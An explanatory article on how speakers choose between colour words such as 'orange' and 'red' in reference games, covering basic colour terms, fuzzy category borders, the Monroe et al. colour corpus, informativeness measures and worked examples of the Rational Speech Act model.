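# Choosing between "orange" and "red": colour words in referential communication, and why machines find them hard

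## Basic colour words and the reference game

Referential communication is the use of language to pick out one thing from among others. People often do this with colour words, but each colour word covers a range of shades, and the shade a speaker means depends partly on what else is in view. Suppose three chips lie on a table: a reddish orange, a red that leans towards orange, and a blue. A speaker who wants the listener to take the first chip says "orange". The word could also describe the second chip if it were alone, yet the listener picks the first. Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025) show a real item of this kind in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners*, where "orange" also applies to a distractor (a chip the listener should not pick), but "red" suits that distractor better in context. If the reddish orange chip were instead beside a yellower orange one,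 a speaker might well call it "the red one".

### Basic colour terms

A manufacturer could in principle produce a million colour chips of which no two would match side by side, according to the vision scientist Boynton, in *Insights gained from naming the OSA colors*. Nobody can have a separate name for each, so every colour word covers a region of many distinguishable shades. (Whether the words in turn alter how people see the shades is a separate debate, the subject of an encyclopedia entry by Winawer and Witthoft (2020).)

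Short, common colour words matter most here. Berlin and Kay's *Basic Color Terms* (1969) set out to separate them from the rest of a language's colour vocabulary. According to Hardin's summary in *Berlin and Kay Theory*, a basic colour term applies to a wide class of objects (unlike "blonde"), is a single word (unlike "light blue"), and is used reliably by most native speakers (unlike "chartreuse"). English has eleven: red, yellow, green, blue, black, white, grey, orange, brown, pink and purple.

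Boynton and Conrad Olson tested whether such a list reflects more than the taste of the people who drew it up. They showed people 424 colour chips one at a time against a grey surround, in random order and then in reverse. Each person had five seconds to name each chip with a single word of their choice. Boynton reports that people used every basic term more consistently from one showing to the next than any other colour word, and agreed with one another more about it. They also named chips faster when they used basic terms. The number of other colour words varied widely between people, from as few as four to more than fifty.

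Basic colour words such as "orange" have a large advantage in communication because a speaker can count on a stranger to know them and use them for roughly the same colours. The same is not true of "coral". Researchers have since come to treat basicness as a matter of degree, and ordinary speakers use more than the eleven basic words. In *Colour in Translation*, Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected freely chosen colour names and estimated that covering the whole range of colours takes at least 32 names in British English and 47 in American English. Words such as "salmon" and "peach" give a speaker finer choices near red and orange, but their borders are also uncertain, and Hardin (1998), in *Basic Color Terms and Basic Color Categories*, notes that people apply them with little consistency or agreement.

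### Why the border between red and orange is a zone

Berlin and Kay gave their informants a grease pencil and a chart of colour chips covered by a transparent sheet. For each basic term, the informant marked the best example and then outlined the region the word could cover. The best examples, or foci, clustered tightly, even across languages, but Hardin describes the outlines as unreliable, with low consistency and low agreement within any one language.

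In 1978 Kay and Chad McDaniel therefore replaced the idea that a chip either is or is not red with fuzzy sets, in which membership runs from 0 to 1. A best example of red has membership 1 in "red", a green has 0, and a chip near the border with orange has intermediate membership in both "red" and "orange". Here, "applicability" means this membership score, and a "borderline chip" is one to which both words apply to some degree. In the opening scene, "orange" might have an applicability of 0.7 for the target and 0.4 for the redder distractor (the figures are invented), so the word would be acceptable for both chips but fit the target better.

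Repeated naming supports this. Many of Boynton's chips were called "red" on one occasion and "orange" on another, but none was ever called "red" once and "yellow" another time. Boynton therefore calls orange a bridge between red and yellow. The red and yellow regions do not touch, and anyone moving from one to the other passes through orange.

In *Perceptual Asymmetry Between Hue Categories*, Kadyrgali, Toganas and colleagues (2026) used colour judgements from 2,496 people to fit a membership curve to each of nine hue names around the 360-degree colour wheel. The curves for "red" and "orange" cross at 12.5 degrees, where a chip belongs equally to both, and they overlap over 15 degrees. An overlap of 15 degrees is not especially wide (green and cyan overlap over 47 degrees), but it is more than half the width of orange itself, which spans only 27.5 degrees if we count the hues where its membership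 is at least one half. Only hue varied in the stimuli, and the researchers warn that the borders may shift when saturation and intensity change as well.

An applicability of 0.5 can mean several things. Half the population may draw a sharp line on one side of the chip and half on the other, each person may waver, or each person may consistently see that the word fits only moderately well. Differences between people can't explain all of the spread, because Boynton found that the same person could change names between showings. Lars Sivik's work offers more direct evidence for the last possibility. As Hardin recounts, Sivik had people in Sweden rate from 1 to 5 how well each sample exemplified a given colour word, and their ratings gave him a graded structure for each category. Still, a curve fitted to a crowd's choices is only a stand-in for the applicability that one speaker and one listener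 have in mind, and the speaker and listener may differ enough to matter for a borderline chip.

Colour categories can have unclear borders even when a learner is taught only clear examples, with no disagreement about their names. Tetsuro Matsuzawa trained a chimpanzee, Ai, to press a key with a particular symbol for the best example of each of the eleven basic categories, and then tested her on 40 chips from around the hue circle. According to Hardin, she gave 28 of them the same name in all ten sessions. She gave the other 12 the names of both neighbouring categories at different times, and took longer to name them.

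The range of "red" also depends on which other words a speaker may use. Hardin describes a 1967 experiment in which Aleeza Beare and Michael Siegel let people describe spectral lights with "red" and "yellow" but not "orange". People then described light of around 590 nanometres entirely as a mixture of the two. When "orange" was allowed, they used "red" and "yellow" for a narrower range of lights, and nobody used either word for a light of 590 nanometres. Adding a half-familiar word does not have this effect. When David Miller later told participants that "chartreuse" meant a colour halfway between green and yellow and let them use it, "yellow" and "green" kept nearly the same range as before. The effect of "orange" on "red" is a kind of context effect, but it comes from the vocabulary rather than from the objects on the table.

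### Reading a colour distance

To vary the neighbours of a chip in a controlled way, an experimenter needs a measure of how different two colours look. The usual one rests on CIELAB, a colour space that the International Commission on Illumination adopted in 1976. It gives each colour three coordinates: L\* for lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white); a\*, which runs roughly from green to red; and b\*, which runs roughly from blue to yellow. The simplest colour difference is the straight-line distance between two points,

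ΔE = √((ΔL\*)² + (Δa\*)² + (Δb\*)²).

In any such "uniform" space, a given distance is meant to look equally large from any starting point and in any direction. Boynton doubts that an ordinary Euclidean space can do this exactly, and CIELAB does not. Later formulas keep CIELAB's three coordinates but correct the distance, mainly by shrinking differences between strong colours, which the plain formula exaggerates.

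Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues used a corrected formula of this sort in *Colors in Context* to build the main corpus of colour descriptions. They required any two colours in a display to be at least 5 apart, so that people could see the difference, and took 20 as the dividing line between near and far. For example, the standard web colour "orangered" is about 6 units from the full red of a computer screen and about 27 from the standard web "orange". The plain formula gives 13 and 48, so it matters which formula a researcher has used. Two chips somewhat less than 20 apart are therefore easy to tell apart by eye, but it is hard to find a short name that separates them.

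Pairs of colours that are equally far apart on a colour wheel can differ in how hard they are for a speaker to distinguish by name. On the wheel of Kadyrgali and colleagues, green takes up 96 degrees and yellow 15.5, so a step that stays well inside green may cross all of yellow.

The look of a patch depends on what surrounds it as well as on the light it sends to the eye, which is why Boynton preferred to show his chips singly in a grey booth. If a speaker changes from "orange" to "red" when the neighbouring chip changes, part of the cause could be that the target now looks a little redder. An experimenter can reduce this effect by separating the patches on a neutral background, but a change of word alone does not prove that the speaker was thinking of the listener.

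### The reference game

In naming experiments of the kind described so far, a person in a booth says "orange" with no listener, and the answer has no consequences. In a reference game, the speaker and the listener see the same small set of objects, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The pair succeeds if the listener picks the target, so the speaker's choice of word can affect the outcome.

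The method goes back to two studies of 1964. Seymour Rosenberg and Bertram Cohen gave a speaker two words, one of them marked, and asked for a clue that would let a listener identify the marked word. They proposed that speakers choose a clue in two steps. The speaker first thinks of a clue associated with the target, then compares how strongly it is associated with each word and discards it if it doesn't favour the target enough. "Orange" in the opening scene would pass this check, though not by much. Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer used drawings that had no ready-made names, and found that partners who referred to the same drawing repeatedly used shorter and shorter phrases for it.

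The game has two merits for studying colour words. First, success is measurable, because a listener who guesses among three chips will be right a third of the time, and anything above that shows that the description carried information. Second, the experimenter can keep the target the same while changing the chips next to it, so a change in the description must come from the change in the display or from chance, which repetition can control for. Monroe and colleagues give an example from their corpus in which the same target is "purple" beside one pair of distractors and "blue" beside another, which a fixed list of chips and their names could not have predicted.

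We can't tell from the score how the pair succeeded, because different strategies can lead to the same choice. The listener in the opening scene may have reasoned that a speaker who wanted the other chip would have said "red", or may simply have taken the chip that looked most orange.

The idea that listeners reason about what the speaker could have said comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), Grice proposed that people in a conversation normally expect one another to cooperate, and he set out what this involves in four groups of maxims. Speakers should say as much as the purpose of the exchange requires and no more (quantity), say what they believe to be true and have evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner). Listeners who assume that a speaker is following these maxims can work out more than the words literally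 convey.

For the three chips, the maxim of Quantity rules out "the warm-coloured one", because it fits two of them, and discourages "the reddish orange one, not the red one and not the blue one", because it is longer than the listener needs. Whether the maxim permits plain "orange" depends on how one interprets the word. If "orange" is either true or false of a chip, and is true of two chips here, the speaker has said too little. If it applies by degrees, the speaker has said enough as long as it fits the target clearly better than the other chips. The maxim does not specify how much better counts as "clearly", and much of the later theory is an attempt to quantify this.

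### Whether to mention colour, which word to choose, and how to understand it

Studies of colour in reference often concern whether speakers mention colour at all, which is a different decision from the one in the opening scene. A speaker referring to a red cup beside a blue plate can say "the cup" or "the red cup". Speakers often include the colour even when the noun would be enough, in apparent breach of Quantity, and psychologists have argued at length about why.

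Similar colours affect both whether speakers mention colour and which colour word they choose, so the two questions are easy to confuse. *Color in Reference Production* reports that speakers mentioned colour less often when the target and the distractors were similar in colour. The experimenters also examined how easy each colour was to name, and found that most of the effect came from the difficulty of naming similar colours rather than from colour being less useful. Speakers were partly avoiding a hard choice of word. How often they mention colour is therefore weak evidence of whether they would call a borderline chip "orange" or "red" once they had decided to mention its colour.

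In a reference game with colour patches, speakers don't have to decide whether to mention colour, because hardly anything else distinguishes them. The patches have the same shape and size, and "the left one" doesn't help if the two partners see them in different orders, as they did in the games of Monroe and colleagues. The subject from here on is which colour word the speaker chooses and how the listener interprets it.

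The speaker and the listener have different tasks. The speaker knows the target and can choose from the whole vocabulary, including "orange", "red", "reddish orange" and "the lighter one", while the listener hears the chosen word and has only three chips to search. A listener can therefore do well with a word that he or she would never have produced, and a speaker can mislead with a word that seems natural. This can happen with the borderline chip if the speaker's border between red and orange lies a few degrees to one side of the listener's. The speaker says "red" in good faith, but the listener sees the other chip as the better red and picks it.

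## What people say when the distractors change

The corpus that Monroe and colleagues published in 2017 is the best record of how often such misunderstandings happen and how speakers try to avoid them. They recruited 967 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paired them to play games of 50 rounds. In each round, both players saw a chat box and three colour patches on a neutral background. A frame on the speaker's screen marked the target, and the listener clicked on a patch to end the round. Either player could write at any time, but 90% of rounds had only one message.

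The researchers removed unfinished games, games whose players reported confusion or were not native speakers of English, and messages longer than about 14 words. That left 948 games, with 46,994 rounds and 53,365 messages from speakers.

### Far, split and close displays

In a far round, any two of the colours were more than 20 apart by the corrected CIELAB formula. In a split round, one distractor was within 20 of the target and the other was farther away. In a close round, all three colours were within 20 of one another. Each game had equal numbers of the three kinds of round, in random order. For example, a round with the web colour "orangered" as the target and pure red and the web colour "orange" as the distractors would be a split round, because only the red is within 20 of the target.

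The colours were also restricted to a single lightness, so the corpus contains no black or white (Monroe, Hu and colleagues, 2018, *Generating Bilingual Pragmatic Color References*). A red and an orange chip can differ only in hue and in how strong or greyish they are. "Lightness" here is a coordinate of the file format, which Potts (2020), one of the corpus's creators, describes in a guide to the data. Pure yellow and pure blue have the same lightness value, although yellow looks far lighter. Players could therefore still write "The darker blue one", the first message in the corpus.

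Listeners picked the target in 97% of far rounds, 90% of split rounds and 83% of close rounds. Poor wording may not explain every error. The players used their own uncalibrated screens, so a patch could look different to the speaker and the listener, and two chips 6 apart in the data could be harder or easier to tell apart on a particular screen. The players also had little to gain from extra care. In the later Mandarin version of the game, workers earned two dollars for 50 rounds and one cent more for each target the listener identified. The differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute scores because every pair played all three kinds of round on the same two screens.

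### Longer messages and more comparisons

Speakers' messages changed along with the difficulty of the display, as these figures from Monroe and colleagues show.

| | Far | Split | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Messages with a comparative ("darker") | 1.7% | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Messages with a superlative ("darkest") | 2.2% | 6.1% | 16.7% |
| Messages with "not" | 2.8% | 10.0% | 12.9% |
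| Messages with a highly specific colour word | 7.0% | 7.6% | 7.4% |

The average message nearly doubled in length from far to close rounds. Potts's examples are "purple" in a far round, "lime" in a split round, and "Medium pink" followed by "the medium dark one" in a close round.

Comparatives were most common in split rounds and superlatives in close rounds. "The darker blue" implies one other, lighter blue, which suits a display where only one distractor is similar to the target. When all three chips are similar, "the darkest" compares the target with both distractors. Negation can also exclude distractors, either by naming them ("not the red or blue one") or by narrowing the speaker's own term ("blue but not bright blue").

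Highly specific words became only slightly more common, rising from 7.0% of messages to 7.6% and 7.4%. The researchers counted a message as highly specific if it contained a colour word deeper than level 7 in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy from general to specific. "Teal" (depth 8) and "magenta" (9) qualify, while "purple" and "pink" (both 7) do not. The rise is statistically reliable but tiny compared with the growth in message length. Most speakers facing a similar distractor added words to a common term instead of looking for a rarer one. Monroe and colleagues suggest this is because a speaker who knows the exact word may doubt that the listener knows it too.

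Common terms also seem to remain useful until colours are very similar. *Color in Reference Production* found that similarity affected speakers' use of colours with a basic term only when the target and distractors were very close in colour, though still distinguishable.

The WordNet score does not capture some changes that matter for borderline chips. It stays the same when a speaker switches from one basic term to another, such as from "purple" to "pink", because both terms are at the same depth. The same would be true of a switch from "orange" to "red".

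### One chip with two names

The same chip has to appear in at least two displays to show that a distractor changed its name, because averages over different targets can't show this. The chip from Monroe and colleagues discussed earlier, called "purple" in one display and "blue" in another, is an example. Both messages are unmodified basic colour terms. As in a change from "orange" to "red", the speaker moves to a neighbouring category rather than to a narrower word within the first one.

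*Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision* (2021) includes two more displays from the corpus with almost the same target, which speakers called "gray" in one and "purple" in the other. *NeLLCom-Lex* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2025) includes three pairs of displays. In the first, speakers called a chip "green" beside a grey and a blue but "sage" beside two other greens. In the second, they called a chip "red" in a far display and "mauve" in a close one. In the third, they used the more specific word in the easy display, where the chip was "grapes", and called it "purple" in the hard one.

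These examples show that such changes occur, but not how often. The researchers chose them as illustrations, and two messages about the same chip may come from two speakers who would have named it differently anyway.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often the same chip is called "orange" in one display and "red" in another. The corpus is public, so someone could do the count, but the sample would be small. In rounds that players solved with one word, 2,524 targets appear at least twice. If their hues were spread evenly around the colour wheel, only about 100 would fall in the 15-degree overlap between "red" and "orange" that Kadyrgali and colleagues measured, and most of those would have just two names on record. The claim that English speakers switch between "orange" and "red" as the distractors change therefore rests on analogy with pairs such as "purple" and "blue", and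 on what is known about the border between "orange" and "red".

### Measuring how narrow a word is

There is much better evidence that speakers use narrower words in harder displays. Gualdoni and Boleda (2024), in *Why do objects have many names?*, worked with the 16,168 rounds of the corpus in which the speaker used one word and the listener chose correctly. They wanted a score for how much a colour word tells a listener, whatever the display. Their idea was that a word is more informative if the chips people use it for are more alike. For a word *w*, they took the distance *d* between every pair of chips that speakers had named with it, and averaged these distances to get the word's spread:

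S(w) = (1/N) Σ d(oᵢ, oⱼ),

where N is the number of pairs. The word's informativeness is the inverse of its spread,

I(w) = 1/S(w),

which they multiplied by 100 for readability. "Purple" scores 2.30 and "magenta" 2.93. Two chips that speakers called "purple" are thus about 43 apart on average, and two that they called "magenta" about 34. The distances here come from the plain CIELAB formula, so they are not comparable with the thresholds of 5 and 20 that define the three kinds of round.

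Gualdoni and Boleda then asked whether the informativeness of the speaker's word depends on the distance between the target and the nearest distractor. To compare words used for the same chip, they kept only chips that occurred at least twice, leaving 5,491 data points for 2,524 targets. They fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows each chip and each speaker a separate baseline and slope. Informativeness fell by about 0.01 for each additional unit of distance (p < 0.001).

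If the nearest distractor is 50 units farther away, the speaker's word is about 0.5 points less informative, roughly the difference between "magenta" and "purple" (0.63) or "grass" and "green" (0.48). Zhang and colleagues give the human slope as 0.008, which would make the drop 0.4. In Gualdoni and Boleda's example pair of displays, the speaker wrote "magenta" when the nearest distractor was a purple 17 units away and "purple" when it was a green 54 units away. The model predicts a drop of only about 0.37 for that change, a little over half the actual drop of 0.63. An average of this size could come from some speakers switching words while others use the same word for both displays.

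The slope was about twice as steep when Gualdoni and Boleda used all the one-word rounds as when they held the chip constant, so part of the raw relationship may come from which chips happened to appear in easy and hard rounds.

The selection of rounds also limits what the result covers. The analysis leaves out rounds in which the speaker used more than one word, such as "reddish orange", or in which a single word misled the listener. The version of the data set that Zhang and colleagues used has 9,309 far rounds, 3,886 split rounds and 2,239 close rounds, which includes 59% of the far rounds in the corpus but only 14% of the close ones. Some words are also used much more often than others. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, count 49 different words in the human data. In the portion they used for training, the average word occurs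 328 times and the most common 2,585 times.

The measure also gives little information about moves between neighbouring basic terms. "Orange" and "red" can differ in informativeness if speakers use one of them for a wider range of chips, but the score would rise if a speaker switched from the wider term to the narrower one, whether or not the new word separated the target from the distractor.

### Chips that are very good examples of a name

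Some speakers in the corpus used a narrower or broader word than the display seemed to require. Gualdoni and Boleda found that in many of these cases, the target was very typical of its name.

One speaker called a chip "mint" when the nearest distractor was 51 units away and "green" would have been enough. "Mint" scores 3.34 and "green" 2.59, but the chip was an excellent example of mint. Another speaker wrote only "blue", which scores 1.71, when the nearest distractor was 6 units away and could also be called blue. The listener still chose correctly, because the target was a much better example of blue. Monroe and colleagues describe a similar case where a speaker wrote "blue" although two of the chips were shades of blue. They suggest that the players expected the other one to be called "teal" or "cyan".

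Both papers attribute the "blue" cases to reasoning about alternatives, though a listener who simply picked the bluest chip would have made the same choice.

Typicality should matter less for a reddish orange, because a chip on the border is not a very good example of either "orange" or "red". Typicality therefore favours neither word as strongly as it favoured "mint" in the easy display. If Gualdoni and Boleda are right about typicality, distractors should influence the name most when the chip is borderline.

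Other apparent exceptions come from the measure. Speakers in hard displays often wrote just "bright", "dark" or "light". These words get very low informativeness scores because people use them for chips all over the colour space, yet "dark" can pick out one of three blues, perhaps as short for "the dark one". Gualdoni and Boleda's score also assumes that the chips for a word form a convex region, in which any colour between two members is also a member. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption against the human data and found that the chips for a word filled, on average, only 32% of the smallest convex region containing them. Some of the gaps must be colours that never came up, or that came up and got another name.

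### Whether one name per colour would be enough

A vocabulary in which a chip can be "purple" or "magenta" is larger than it needs to be. To find out what speakers gain from the extra words, Gualdoni and Boleda simulated communication with three vocabularies. In the actual vocabulary, each chip had both a general and a specific name, and the speaker used the general one unless the distractor shared it. In the second, each chip had only its general name, and in the third, only its specific name. The simulation paired every chip that had at least two names in the corpus with every other such chip. If the speaker's word applied to both chips in a pair, the listener guessed and was right half the time.

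They also tested the idea on people. They took 100 displays from the English one-word rounds, spread evenly from hard to easy. Where they could, they replaced the original name with the broadest or narrowest name given to the same chip elsewhere. Native English speakers then acted as listeners. The table gives their accuracy, with the average informativeness of the words shown in brackets.

| Names available | Simulation, English | Simulation, Mandarin | Human listeners, English |
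|---|---|---|---|
| General and specific | 98% (2.78) | 99% (1.99) | 96% (3.33) |
| General only | 93% (2.56) | 93% (1.83) | 81% (2.36) |
| Specific only | 96% (3.99) | 98% (3.13) | 89% (4.24) |

The actual vocabulary had the highest accuracy every time. Speakers could achieve this with words only slightly more informative than the general ones, so they presumably would not need to use rare words often, which take longer to read and produce. However, the simulation assumes that any two chips are equally likely to appear together, which makes most displays easy.

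The human test is suggestive at best. There were only three listeners, and each saw a different set of names, so the gap between 96% and 81% may partly reflect differences between two listeners. The original names also had an advantage because they came from successful rounds. Still, accuracy was much lower on displays with a substituted name, as expected. The listener given broader names scored 69% on those displays and 98% on the unchanged ones, while the listener given narrower names scored 81% and 95%.

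One of the errors shows why a narrower word is not always better. The original speaker called the target "pink". Gualdoni and Boleda replaced this with "mauve", a more informative word by their measure, and the listener chose a distractor that could also be called mauve. "Pink" had worked because the target was a better example of pink than the distractor was. A word helps the listener when it fits the target better than it fits the other chips, however broad the word is.

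### The same game in Mandarin

The 2018 Mandarin study repeated the game with Chinese speakers and yielded 5,774 messages, about a tenth as many as in English. Monroe and colleagues recruited the players on the same website and kept the same thresholds. Players had to pass comprehension questions in Chinese, in a format that prevented them from pasting them into a translation program.

As in English, Chinese speakers wrote longer messages and used more negation and superlatives when the colours were more similar. Comparatives were about equally common in split and close rounds, whereas in the English data they peaked in split rounds. The counting method may partly explain this difference. Monroe and colleagues searched the Chinese messages for the words *gèng* ("more") and *bǐ* (used in comparisons), which misses comparisons made without those words.

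Chinese speakers used fewer highly specific colour words than English speakers and more often borrowed the name of a thing, such as *cǎo* ("grass") or *hǎi* ("ocean"). In random samples of 200 messages from each language, such nouns appeared in 13.5% of the Chinese messages and 3.5% of the English ones. One possible reason is that Mandarin has fewer basic colour terms. Berlin and Kay listed six, with none for orange. But one player described a target as *bú liàng de chéngsè*, "not-bright orange". Amazon's site accepted only workers in the United States at the time, so English may have influenced players' word choices.

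Gualdoni and Boleda found no effect of the distractors on informativeness when they ran their analysis of repeated chips on the Mandarin data, but they had only 60 data points for 29 chips. The estimated slope was 0.00 with a standard error of 0.01. The English slope was only about 0.01, and a test this small could not have detected an effect of that size. Across all the Mandarin one-word data, informativeness did fall as the nearest distractor moved away, by about 0.01 per unit (p < 0.05), but that analysis compares different chips.

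## First account: fixed meanings and reasoning about the listener

The first account explains all context effects by how well a word fits the target compared with the distractors, as in Gualdoni and Boleda's example of "pink" and "mauve". On this view, the meanings of "orange" and "red" are fixed, so how well each word applies to a given shade does not depend on the other chips in the display. Distractors affect which word speakers choose because speakers consider which chip a listener would pick on hearing each word, and they affect how listeners interpret that word because listeners consider what else the speaker could have said.

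Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, introduced the best-known version of this account, the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, present it as replacing Grice's maxims with a single principle, that speakers tell the listener as much as possible with as little effort as possible.

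### The three formulas

The basic model, which *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) calls "Vanilla RSA", has three layers. The first is a literal listener, who uses only how well the word fits each chip:

L₀(c | w) = A(w, c) · P(c) / Σ A(w, c′) · P(c′).

Here A(w, c) is the applicability of word w to chip c. P(c) is the prior probability that c is the target, before anyone has spoken, and the sum runs over all the chips in the display. Frank and Goodman allowed A to be only 1 or 0, so a word was either true or false of an object. Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, let A take any value between 0 and 1 to explain why speakers mention colours they don't need to. A theory of borderline chips needs graded values too.

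The second layer is a speaker who has this literal listener in mind:

S₁(w | c) ∝ exp(α · log L₀(c | w) − κ(w)).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A word's probability is its value on the right-hand side divided by the total of those values for every word the speaker could use. The logarithm measures how sure the literal listener would become of the right chip. Without costs, the right-hand side is L₀(c | w) raised to the power α.

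The parameter α is the speaker's rationality. At 0, if the words have equal cost, the speaker picks one at random. At 1, the speaker uses each word in proportion to how well it would work, and as α grows, the speaker comes to choose the best word every time. The term κ(w) is the word's cost, which makes the speaker less likely to use it in any display. A word may be costly because it is long or rare, for instance. Listeners seem to allow for costs. Goodman and Frank describe one experiment that put a dollar price on some messages and another that varied how quickly the speaker could type on an on-screen keyboard. In both, people's interpretations depended on how costly the messages were.

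The third layer is the pragmatic listener, who applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's behaviour:

L₂(c | w) ∝ S₁(w | c) · P(c).

For each chip, this listener calculates the probability that a speaker who meant that chip would choose the word, and weights that probability by the chip's prior.

### A speaker who switches from "orange" to "red"

The following figures are illustrative. The target is a chip on the border between orange and red, shown once beside a clear red chip and once beside a yellowish orange one. The speaker can say only "orange" or "red", which take equal effort to say. Before hearing a word, the listener considers the two chips in each display equally likely to be the target.

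| Chip | Fit of "orange" | Fit of "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline target | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clear red | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Yellowish orange | 0.9 | 0.1 |

When the target is beside the clear red, a literal listener who hears "orange" picks the target with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83, and one who hears "red" picks it with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36. A speaker with rationality 1 therefore says "orange" with probability 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) = 0.70. When the target is beside the yellowish orange, the two listener probabilities swap, and the speaker says "red" with probability 0.70. With rationality 4, both speaker probabilities rise to 0.97.

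Both words fit the target equally well throughout, so a speaker who named it without thinking of the listener would say "orange" half the time in both displays. The model speaker changes words between displays only because the literal listener would make different mistakes in each. If the other chip were blue, neither word would fit it, so both would identify the target perfectly and the speaker would have no preference. The account therefore predicts that speakers will use both names for a borderline chip when the distractors are far from it in colour, and settle on one when a distractor is a similar red or orange.

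### A listener who considers the unused word

In many displays the pragmatic listener and the literal listener choose the same chip, as when "blue" picked out the bluest of several blues. To tell the two listeners apart, an experimenter needs a display in which the spoken word fits the distractor slightly better than the target, but another word fits the distractor better still. The numbers below are again illustrative, with rationality 1, no costs and equal priors.

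| | Target | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of "orange" | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Fit of "red" | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Literal listener's belief on hearing "orange" | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Chance that a speaker who means this chip says "orange" | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief on hearing "orange" | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The literal listener favours the distractor because it is a better example of orange than the target. The pragmatic listener reasons that a speaker who meant the distractor would probably have said "red", which would have identified it with probability 0.9. A speaker who meant the target could not have relied on "red", because the word hardly fits it. The pragmatic listener therefore chooses the target.

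### The case for fixed meanings

On this account, a person who has learned how well "orange" and "red" fit each shade can name chips in a new display, or interpret someone else's names for them, without learning anything more. These learned values of fit also explain how people name a chip on its own, why they rename it when the distractors change, and how a listener can identify the target from a word that fits another chip better.

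The model became known through Frank and Goodman's experiment. According to their supplement, 745 participants each made one judgement about a set of three objects that differed in two of three features (colour, shape and texture). One group played the speaker and split a $100 stake between two words, such as "blue" and "circle", to bet on which they would use for a marked object. A second group read that the speaker had used a word the participants didn't know, and bet on which object it referred to. Their bets served as the prior. A third group was told the word and then bet on the objects.

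The model had no parameters to adjust, because Frank and Goodman fixed rationality at 1 and assumed that all words take equal effort to use. Under these settings, the speaker is twice as likely to choose a word that is true of one object as a word that is true of two. The predictions correlated with speakers' average bets at 0.98 and with listeners' at 0.99. The listener correlation fell to 0.87 without the predictions of 0 and 100, which are the easiest to get right. The experiment did not test graded meanings, because all the colours were plain red, blue or green.

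Other work gives better evidence that listeners think about the speaker as well as the objects. Someone who hears that some of the letters contained cheques usually infers that not all of them did. Goodman and Frank describe an experiment that varied whether the speaker had opened all the letters or only some. Listeners drew different conclusions in the two cases, as the model predicts. A listener who only matched words to situations would draw the same conclusion in both. The colour corpus can't provide a similar test because both players always see all three chips.

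### Which other words could the speaker have used?

The pragmatic listener's probability of 0.69 for the target depends on "orange" and "red" being the only options. Suppose the speaker could also say "peach", which fits the target 0.9 and the distractor 0.1. A speaker who meant the target would then usually prefer "peach" and would say "orange" with probability only 0.32, while a speaker who meant the distractor would say "orange" with probability 0.35. On hearing "orange", the pragmatic listener now gives the target 0.47 and picks the distractor instead. With rationality 4 the drop is larger, from 0.90 without "peach" to 0.36 with it.

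A theory of this kind must therefore specify which words the listener thinks the speaker considered. Franke and Degen (2016) give an example in *Reasoning in Reference Games*. If someone complains of a hurt finger, we assume it isn't the thumb, because "thumb" is a short, obvious word that the speaker would have used. We are much less sure that a hurt toe isn't the big toe, because "big toe" doesn't come to mind so easily. By the same reasoning, "orange" should steer a listener away from a chip that is a good red, but not from one whose only better name is "burnt sienna".

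Children's errors also suggest that the list of alternatives matters. In one study that Goodman and Frank discuss, most five-year-olds accepted that "some" of the horses had jumped over a fence when all three had. Yet even three-year-olds show signs of making similar inferences in games where the alternatives are simple objects in plain view. One explanation is that young children can reason about what a speaker didn't say but don't think of "all" as an alternative to "some".

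The problem is smaller for "orange" and "red" than for most words, since everyone knows them. It returns when speakers use phrases, as they often did in close displays, because they can say "reddish orange", "the less red one", "orange but not bright orange" or any longer combination. Monroe and colleagues point out that if the set of messages is infinite, there is generally no exact way to compute the total by which the speaker formula divides. They approximated the total with messages sampled from a trained neural network.

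Goodman and Frank listed where the alternatives come from among the field's open questions. Experimenters have usually written the list of alternatives themselves, which makes the model easy to test but also lets them choose, perhaps without noticing, the words that make its predictions accurate.

More recent work uses language models for this task. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) describe a framework with three kinds of component. Proposers are language models that suggest alternatives, evaluators (also language models in their studies) judge them, and selectors are ordinary programmed rules that choose among them. The framework follows several attempts from 2025, some by members of the same group, to combine language models with explicit models of reasoning.

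One of their case studies is a reference game in which short texts describe the objects. A language model generates descriptions of the target, and in a second step a language model checks whether each description is true of each object. The program then counts how many distractors each description excludes. If no description excludes them all, the program keeps the best ones and returns to the first step to add a detail, for up to five rounds. This method is related to RSA, but it follows an older procedure, Dale and Reiter's Incremental Algorithm, and doesn't calculate what a listener would believe.

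Tsvilodub and colleagues found that language models were good at proposing alternatives but less reliable at evaluating them. The models did better at intuitive judgements than at the formal measures that pragmatic theories require. For colours, a language model could supply "peach" and "burnt sienna" without anyone having to write them down, but an RSA model of the speaker also needs a number between 0 and 1 for how well "peach" fits each chip. Adding "peach" improves the prediction only if the word would have occurred to the speaker while typing, and a language model can easily produce more colour words than a person thinks of in a few seconds.

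### What the free parameters can absorb

If speakers in the first example said "orange" 80% of the time beside the clear red, a rationality of about 1.6 would reproduce that rate. A different value could match any other rate between 50% and 100%, so a good fit to a single display would be little evidence for the account.

Cost can be adjusted just as freely to fit a speaker's choices in one display. If "orange" cost 0.85 more than "red", perhaps because it is the rarer word, a speaker with rationality 1 would use the two equally often beside the clear red. But the same cost applies in every display, so this speaker would say "red" about 85% of the time beside the yellowish orange. Because a difference in cost always favours the same word, it can't explain why a speaker switches words when only the distractor changes.

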